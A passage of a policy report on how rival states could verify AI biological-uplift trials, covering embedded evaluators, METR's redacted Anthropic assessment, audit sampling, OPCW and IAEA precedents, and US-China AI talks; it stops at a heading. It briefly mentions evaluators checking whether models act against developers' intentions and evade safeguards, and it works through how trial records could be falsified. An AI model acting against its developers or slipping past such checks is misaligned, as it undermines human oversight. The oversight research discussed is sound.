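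SecureBio decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish, using a list called the BioTIER refusal set and consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. This partly solves the problem that outsiders can't tell whether details of a trial are kept secret as trade secrets or as information hazards. Under SecureBio's rules, a company can't pass off an embarrassing result as a biological danger, because SecureBio makes that judgement.

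SecureBio also keeps some test questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's score on these with its score on questions that others have seen. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have trained on them. Developers receive only summary scores for SecureBio's private tests, so they can't prepare a model for particular questions.

These methods work well for tests that SecureBio runs itself. It completed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks, and another evaluator with the same access could repeat much of it. An uplift trial is harder to repeat because the participants have already learned from the first one, and a fresh group would need weeks in a laboratory. A reviewer therefore has to work from the records or observe the trial in person.

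### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see this material and publish their conclusions about the risks, which is a form of attestation. METR publishes its own reports, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

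OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They are mainly examining whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this, so their work doesn't cover biological uplift. The terms of the assessments still show what a company will and won't allow a reviewer to do.

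Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, internal tests and many transcripts. They take no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An unredacted version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

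Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under a halt trigger, a halt would most likely concern a new model, which the developer might never have released. A reviewer bound by this restriction couldn't then tell a rival state anything about it.

Under another condition of Apollo Research's agreement, its team can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But the rule would make it hard to use an employee's account of a suppressed trial.

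Apollo Research and OpenAI were soon arguing about access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six evaluators working for four months across training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits of its work publicly. A reviewer without that right might have had to publish a weak report without explaining why it was weak.

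### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest recent test of attestation came on 5 November 2026, when METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Like a reviewer of secret biological weapons trials, METR had to report a conclusion of public importance while keeping much of the evidence secret.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple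 were near 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

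Readers could still see one public measure of progress, an index that combines scores from many tests. METR calculated that it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly what they were taking on trust. The kinds it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

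Readers couldn't check the reasoning that led from the evidence to the conclusion. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and readers have little to test that figure against. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different estimate. An uplift trial would be easier to vouch for in this respect, since a reviewer can count how many people produced a virus. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the result shows a danger to the world.

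The reviewers did find a difference between Anthropic's public and private claims that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had prepared two versions of its August 2026 risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR agreed in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.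 A reviewer of an uplift trial could compare a state's summary with its secret record in the same way.

METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Nor does METR object to redactions automatically. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. Because METR reports this each time, readers can see that the November assessment required much more trust than the earlier one.

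The review also had weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR had conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them, and a rival state would assume that a developer might try.

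Anthropic withheld the full report even from an allied country's parliament. A British parliamentary committee asked for it in November, and White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial sensitivity would be a stronger reason to refuse China, whose developers are among the competitors the information might help.

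### What an audit could catch

A reviewer who can inspect only part of a trial record has to decide which part. Suppose a secret trial had 77 people with the model and 76 without, and that 4 and 5 of them really succeeded. The state wants to raise a false alarm, so it rewrites nine failures in the model group as successes. It now reports 13 of 77 against 5 of 76, a risk ratio of about 2.6. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a *p*-value of 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. (Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small numbers, gives 0.077. A tenth invented success would bring that below the limit as well.)

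This fraud is easy to catch. Only four of the 13 claimed successes are real, so any five the reviewer checks must include at least one fake.

Now suppose that 13 people with the model really succeeded and the state wants to hide it. It rewrites nine successes as failures and reports 4 of 77. The nine false entries are now among 73 claimed failures, and a reviewer who checks ten of these at random has this chance of finding at least one:

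1 − (64 × 63 × … × 55) ÷ (73 × 72 × … × 64) ≈ 76%.

| Entries checked | Chance of finding an invented success (9 false among 13) | Chance of finding a hidden success (9 false among 73) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 12% |
| 2 | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 100% | 49% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |
| 20 | – | 95% |
| 65 | – | 100% |

The state changes nine entries whether it invents successes or hides them. Because few people succeed at a hard task, invented successes make up most of the recorded successes, while hidden ones are hard to find among the many recorded failures.

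These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises a false entry. If the reviewer recognised one only half the time, five checks would catch the invented successes about 89% of the time, but ten checks would catch the hidden ones only about 48% of the time. Testing stored samples could improve the odds, because a test can show whether a participant's tube contains the correct piece of DNA, and a state hiding a success would have to replace the tube as well as the entry.

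The reviewer also has to check the comparison group. A state could make its model look more dangerous by hiding all five of that group's successes, leaving 4 successes out of 77 in the model group and none out of 76 in the comparison group. That difference looks alarming, although it isn't significant on Fisher's test (*p* = 0.12). A reviewer who checked ten of the 76 claimed failures would find a hidden success only about 52% of the time.

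The state must commit to its list of outcomes before anyone chooses which entries to open. The rival could choose them without seeing any biological details, by sending the reviewer a list of participant numbers.

Checking entries and samples can't detect a trial that the state staged from the start. If trained biologists posed as beginners in the model group, their samples and successes would be genuine. To expose them, the reviewer would have to interview participants and confirm their backgrounds. A state could also give false reassurance without impostors by running a deliberately weak trial, in which every failure would be real.

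An audit therefore protects much better against a false alarm than against false reassurance. A few well-chosen checks can show a rival that the successes behind a halt were real. Before accepting that a model is safe, the rival would want a reviewer to have examined most of the failures and watched the testers recruit participants and set up the model.

### How chemical weapons inspectors use outside laboratories

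The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already produces laboratory results for governments that distrust one another. It oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, China, Russia and almost every other country have joined. When inspectors send samples away for analysis, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to test them. There are designated laboratories in all three of those countries and many others. To earn and keep their designation, laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests, in which they identify chemicals in samples whose contents only the organisers know.

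The laboratories don't know which samples come from an inspection, because the OPCW sends all the samples under code and includes controls. Some controls contain a known chemical, and others contain nothing of interest. If a laboratory misses the known chemical, or reports a chemical weapon in a control that has none, the rest of its results are in doubt. The inspected state may also keep a portion of each sample.

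Confidentiality rules protect what the inspectors learn. The OPCW classifies information at three levels, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A special commission can hear disputes between states over leaks. Governments can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

The organisation used this system in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain had identified a nerve agent and asked the OPCW to check. In April the OPCW published a short summary that confirmed the British finding but left out the chemical's name and structure, so the public had to rely on its attestation. It gave those details in a confidential report that all member states could read, including Russia, which Britain had accused of the attack.

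Russia disputed the result anyway. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that it had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. The control worked as intended, but it also gave Russia an argument against the result. Even good procedures can't make a government accept a result it has decided not to believe, though they can persuade one that is still undecided.

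Blind controls would transfer well to an uplift trial. Before grading, a reviewer could slip correct and faulty pieces of DNA in among the participants' samples, and an expert's plan in among the beginners' plans. If graders failed the expert's plan or passed a faulty sample, the rival would know to distrust their other marks.

Using several laboratories would also work, at least for physical samples from stand-in tasks. An American, a Chinese and a Swiss laboratory could each test part of the same coded tube. The material would be harmless, and none of them would need to read a transcript. But they could only establish what was in the tube, not whether a beginner had made it or a technician had helped. OPCW inspectors deal with a similar problem by collecting samples themselves, or watching others collect them, and sealing them on the spot. In an uplift trial, a reviewer would have to be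 there whenever participants handed in their work.

The OPCW's confidentiality rules are the part of its process least suited to AI trials. The OPCW could give its full Salisbury report to every member state because knowing the name of a nerve agent isn't enough to make or use it. A transcript of an AI coaching a beginner through a dangerous task would be far more useful to an attacker, so nobody could safely send it to more than 190 governments. The rival state would therefore have to accept less information than Russia received about Salisbury.

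### Who could satisfy both rivals?

An imperfect reviewer can still be useful. In the earlier example, the rival that allowed for both honest errors and lies was only 73% sure of the danger after an announcement. If it thinks a reviewer would expose four lies in five, its estimate of the false announcement rate falls from 14.5% to 6.9%, and its belief in the danger rises to 85%. If it would halt only when at least 80% sure, it would need to expect the reviewer to expose slightly more than half of all lies.

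A Chinese official might doubt that the existing evaluators meet even that standard. METR and SecureBio are both American, their staff are subject to American law, and they depend on American companies for access. SecureBio promises to comply with export controls, the same kind of law that made it hard to share the bird flu papers with foreign experts. An American evaluator might need a government licence before showing its evidence to a Chinese colleague.

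The more familiar objection is that reviewers may depend on the companies' money. SecureBio accepts company funding for some assessments and discloses it, but never lets payment depend on the result. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although the company supplied free use of its models. Evaluators that refuse fees still need companies to invite them back, and their staff may want jobs there. A company might even try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

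These ties matter more for a claim of safety than for a claim of danger. A developer usually wants to keep training, so a reviewer eager to please it would tend to report reassuring results. A rival could therefore take an alarming result more seriously if that reviewer confirmed it. This reasoning fails if the developer or its government wants a halt. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for companies to "pace the frontier" before METR's assessment appeared, and a suspicious rival might notice that the finding supported the company's position.

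A panel could address concerns about both the reviewers' nationality and their funding. Each state might nominate scientists and reject some of the other's nominees, with members from third countries holding the deciding votes. Both states would pay into a common fund in advance, so that neither could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding money. The members would need a guaranteed right to publish their verdict and disclose any limits on their access, even for unreleased models. The companies have so far granted such rights only in part.

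Each added reviewer is another person who could leak the record or have it stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A group holding the transcripts of a successful weapons-related trial would attract much more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

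Reviewers can reduce this danger by leaving all the material on site. Anthropic and OpenAI both supply equipment and workspace on their own premises, and a state could do the same in a guarded building. Sampling also helps, because a reviewer who checks five successes and 20 failures never opens most of the record. But the successes are the most dangerous entries, and reviewers will remember some of what they read. The host also controls which files its computers display, so reviewers would have to compare each file with a hash published before they arrived. Few private groups could protect such material against a determined government. This is one argument for giving the work to national AI safety institutes, which can use their governments' systems for handling classified information.

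## Can national AI safety institutes share classified results with a rival?

Some national AI safety institutes already test models together, and allied governments have exchanged classified material for decades. China is outside both arrangements. It has begun to discuss AI risks with the United States, but what the two governments have agreed so far would mainly help them warn each other about an accident and wouldn't let either check the other's trial results.

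### What the institutes' network exchanges

The main group of national institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

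The group took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The members therefore mostly exchange advice about how to test. The network published best practices for independent evaluators in July (NAAIMES, 2026), and Canada's institute wrote its guidance for the group on what evaluators should disclose.

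The members also run joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says the teams met weekly and wrote down choices that testers often leave out of their reports, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. This let the teams discuss how differences in these choices affected the scores.

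This is useful groundwork for a halt trigger. If two honest institutes can get different scores from the same model and the same questions, two governments could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold without either lying. An uplift trial involves many more choices that can affect the result, including whom to recruit and how long to train them. But the first joint test didn't require the institutes to trust each other with secrets, because anyone could download the model and the questions.

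Two later exercises were closer to real misuse, though neither was about biological uplift. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) looks at problems such as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information in AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

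Members have done their more sensitive work in smaller groups. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, including on biology. Those two governments already shared nuclear secrets, so sharing test results required little additional trust.

### How allies share classified material

Suppose the British institute has transcripts of a model helping a beginner through a dangerous procedure and wants to share them with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). British officials first classify the transcripts according to how much harm a leak would do. They then mark which countries may see them and send them over a protected network.

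An American official needs a security clearance to open a classified file. The US government grants a clearance after investigating the official's background, including finances and foreign contacts, and finding no strong reason for distrust. The official must also need that particular file for work, a requirement called "need to know". A submarine expert with a clearance, for example, would not normally meet this requirement for a file about viruses.

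The recipient of a classified file may not pass it to a third country without the consent of the government that produced it, and some markings also forbid sending it to another agency in the recipient's own government. Intelligence services call this originator control, or the third-party rule.

It's hard to see how this could work between rivals. Britain accepts the results of American clearance investigations instead of interviewing American analysts itself, because both governments are looking for people who might be working for an adversary. A Chinese clearance shows that an official is loyal to the Chinese state, which gives Washington a reason to distrust that official. Clearances sometimes fail even inside one country. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance when he posted hundreds of pages of classified material in an online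 chat group, some of it about allies.

Limiting the results to people who need to know them is no easier, since the receiving government decides who those people are. The state that shared the file couldn't see who opened it in Beijing. The head of a Chinese institute might sincerely promise to protect the file and then receive an order to give it to the army. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, because that department restricts chip exports to China.

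No court enforces originator control between states. The usual penalty for breaking it is that the injured government shares less in future. Britain tested this in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. British judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about his treatment. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, objected that publication would endanger intelligence sharing. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. The White House protested, but the two countries continued to share intelligence.

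An old alliance can survive a breach like this because both sides expect to gain from many more years of sharing. Suppose an ally receives material worth 10 units a year and could gain 50 by misusing a single file. If it expects ten more years of sharing, it would lose 100 units to gain 50, so it follows the rule. A rival that expects to receive only one file, about one halt, would lose nothing by misusing it.

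The law is another obstacle. American arms export rules generally prohibit sending China technical data about weapons, including biological ones. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to help any state make or acquire biological weapons. A government that gave a rival the transcripts of a successful weapons-related trial might therefore break the treaty while trying to prevent an epidemic. The legal risk would be lower if the participants had worked only on stand-in tasks.

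### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China Daily reports that Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. President Donald Trump's administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the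 two leaders agreed to use it. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes a Beijing analyst who saw it as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That description seems to fit the AI agreement, since a standing channel gives officials someone to call, which they would need before attempting anything more ambitious.

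Bessent went further on 10 November, telling an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

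The next opportunity came at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The day before it opened, the Chinese official chairing APEC's senior officials said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The consensus was about deploying AI safely and using it responsibly across the region, which is a different matter from testing unreleased models.

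Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call strategic stability. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a round of the AI dialogue, the incident channel or an exchange of testing practices.

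Trump gave a slightly different account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC the leaders had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. He spoke against strong regulation the same day. BigGo Finance is a minor outlet, and undefined guardrails don't commit either government to anything. The exchange that Bessent expected is best treated as a plan until one of the governments reports that it has happened.

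The United States and China were still competing when their leaders met in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. The meeting gave little reason to revise the observation in PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country sees the other as the problem, or the view of analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that there is a shared risk alongside growing competition.

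### Methods, warnings and results

Governments can share methods, warnings or results, and only the last of these would let a rival check a halt.

| What a state shares | Example from an uplift trial | What the rival can do with it | Position between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How to recruit beginners and keep AI away from the comparison group | Run better trials and judge a published summary | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
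| Warnings | News that someone has stolen a dangerous model | Take precautions | The leaders agreed in September to set up a channel |
| Results | Individual outcomes and transcripts for a named model | Check the claim behind a halt | Neither government has announced an agreement |

Methods are the easiest to share. In a 2025 study, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined four areas in which rivals might cooperate: verification of agreements, protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They gave biological tests as an example of work that could leak secrets. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged verification and protocols the most suitable. Bessent's best practices would mostly fall within these areas,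 provided the two sides discussed how to run a test but didn't share their test questions.

Shared methods would make honest mistakes less likely, but they wouldn't stop anyone from lying. In the earlier example, the rival that allowed for both errors and lies was 73% sure of the danger after an announcement. If better methods cut honest errors from 5% to 2%, the rival would be about 77% sure. Even perfect methods would make it only 79% sure, just short of the 80% it required before halting.

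Warnings are also fairly easy to share, because the sender can leave out the evidence. Rivals already share them. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin called Trump to thank the CIA for information that helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

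In both cases Russia could have acted on the tip with little effort, by watching suspects or guarding concert halls. A government should do that even if it thinks the warning is probably false. A state would give up far more by stopping the training of AI models, so it would want to be much surer first. A state could use an incident channel to report that it had found dangerous uplift in a trial, but sending the report over a secure line would not make it more believable.

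A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. The AI channel might still help a little with a halt. The reporting state could tell the rival about a result before announcing it, giving the rival time to ask questions in private and making the announcement look less like an ambush.

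### Who would receive the results in China?

China has no single institute that matches the British or American one. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts and institutions launched in February 2025. It brings together existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In its early months it mainly represented China in discussions abroad, while its member institutions did the testing.

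Some of these bodies take biological risk seriously. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework that treats help with biological weapons as one of the main dangers of advanced models. Crossing the framework's "yellow line" is an early warning, and crossing its "red line" means the danger is unacceptable. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It wanted more detailed work on threats before claiming more.

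The Chinese government has also acknowledged the risk. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about the risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI safety framework, which warns that models could give extremists access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

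An American official with an alarming result would therefore find Chinese scientists who understood it and already worried about the same thing. They could discuss pass marks and recruitment as colleagues. But these scientists wouldn't decide whether China halted, and the officials making that decision would probably want their own security services to examine the evidence. The reporting state couldn't ensure that only a few Chinese virologists saw the record.

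### What if the rival is the weapons programme?

The case against sharing results with a rival government is strongest if that government wants biological weapons itself. A state has more money, laboratories and trained staff than any terrorist group, so giving it the results could do more harm than publishing a vague summary that nobody believes.

The United States and China suspect each other of this. The US State Department believes China once had a biological weapons programme, and has repeatedly reported that it can't determine whether China ended it. China denies ever having had one, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of hiding military work in its biological laboratories.

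In September 2026, Anthropic added to these suspicions with a threat report on researchers outside the United States. The report covered the five disrupted cases of possible weapons work that Bettelheim and Owens describe.

Anthropic did not establish that any of the five cases was weapons work. Research with possible military uses includes much ordinary medicine. For example, a laboratory that studies how a virus infects cells may be looking for a vaccine. The link the company drew to states also doesn't show that a government ordered the work or intended to build a weapon, since many scientists work for state universities and institutes. Anthropic can see what people type into its models and may be able to work out who employs them, but it can't see what happens later in their laboratories.

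The report is still a good reason for caution, because people connected with governments may already be asking AI models for this sort of help. A state that found such a case would struggle to prove it to others without revealing how it had identified the users.

A state programme would gain more from some parts of a trial record than from others. Transcripts of a model coaching beginners would teach little to experienced virologists, who already know how to keep cells alive. Elicitation methods might be worth more, because the programme could apply them to its own country's models. The best openly downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones, so a Chinese programme could produce its own transcripts. This weakens the case for hiding ordinary laboratory advice from Beijing, but not for hiding a method that only the most advanced model had produced.

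The reporting state could share the harmless parts of the record, such as the success counts and recruitment rules. But the rival would have to take the state's word that these were true, because it could not see the material that could prove it.

### Giving the evidence to an international body

Governments have faced a related problem when they caught another state breaking a treaty. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often withhold intelligence that would prove a violation because releasing it would reveal how they got it. A satellite photograph shows the accused state what the satellite can see, and a stolen document may expose the spy who copied it. When states withhold such evidence, the violation goes unpunished.

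Their solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. It receives the intelligence, checks it and acts on it, without passing it to all of its members. A made-up example shows why this can change a state's decision. Suppose that persuading other countries of a violation is worth 100 units to a government and that losing its source would cost 80. If it publishes the evidence, it has a 60% chance of persuading them but is certain to lose the source:

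0.6 × 100 − 80 = −20.

It would therefore stay silent. If it gives the evidence to the organisation instead, other countries see less and the chance of persuading them falls to 50%, but there is only a 10% chance of a leak:

0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 42.

Now it is worth disclosing.

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work, and the agency began to use more intelligence from member states. Carnegie and Carson found that as the agency became better at protecting this intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

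In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. Secret American satellite photographs showed two places where it might have hidden waste from this work. In February 1993, the agency's director, Hans Blix, showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed session. They persuaded the board to demand access to the sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

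The agency has also shown that it can reject evidence from a powerful member. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency's staff concluded that the documents were forged. A rival state would want to see such independence before it trusted any organization with an uplift trial.

However, Carnegie and Carson warn that secrecy gives influence to the states with the best intelligence, because they can steer the agency towards some suspects and away from others. The accused state may also be unable to answer evidence it can't see. Iran dismissed documents about its alleged weapons research as fabrications and complained that it hadn't received copies. The agency couldn't supply some of them because the governments that had provided them hadn't given permission.

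In an uplift trial, unlike these cases, the reporting state would be giving the organisation evidence about its own model. The closest match to Carnegie and Carson's dilemma would be a rival learning from a spy that the trial was a fake. The rival might keep quiet to protect the spy, so an organisation that could hold such evidence safely would help to expose the lie. For the trial record itself, a leak would do much more harm than the loss of a source. If a leaked transcript would do 1,000 units of harm in the example above, the state should disclose only if the chance of a leak were below 5%.

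The International Atomic Energy Agency has handled information this dangerous, but its method wouldn't work for biological weapons. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, inspectors found designs for a nuclear weapon. The agency sealed them, had inspectors from countries with nuclear weapons examine them, and let the United States take them away for safekeeping in 2004. Those inspectors' governments already knew how to build such a weapon and could legally have one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for every member, so no equivalent group of countries has experts who could read the trial results without anyone asking why they needed to know.

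In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft AI treaty that includes an organisation of this type. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that would track advanced chips and monitor how members used them. One of the body's divisions would receive information from members' intelligence services, protect classified and commercial material along with its sources, and help decide when to inspect a suspicious site.

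These rules closely follow the nuclear model, and they suit the violations the draft is meant to catch. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, whatever the resulting model can do, so the technical body would look for hidden chips and forbidden training runs and would not need to read biological transcripts. A halt trigger based on uplift would let states keep training until a trial found danger, but a body acceptable to both sides would then have to judge the trial. Even if the two governments could agree on such a body, giving it the success counts, the coded samples and a small selection of records would be safer than giving it everything.

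## Can a result be checked without revealing the records?

An international body that holds even a few secret transcripts could leak them. This risk would not arise if a rival state could learn a trial's result without anyone outside the trial reading the records. Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar problem, because they have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. Researchers have developed two ways to do this, and both could in principle work for an uplift trial.

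### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device or procedure that examines secret material and reveals only the answer to an agreed question. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes two early prototypes that showed a green light if they detected fissile material and a red light if they didn't. A later version tests for weapons-grade plutonium, which is mostly plutonium-239. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) explains that this device calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 from gamma rays. It shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, because a government may want to hide the exact mix in its warheads.

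Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the light comes from a real measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the owner will probably keep the device before an inspection, and so will have a chance to tamper with it. The owner also knows the threshold, so it knows exactly which fakes would pass.

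Britain and Norway tried to make the device easy to check. They designed it jointly, built it from ordinary electronic components, and wrote two versions of its software to see which was easier for an inspector to verify. They also tested it on plutonium in Scotland. After eight years they still described it as a research tool.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

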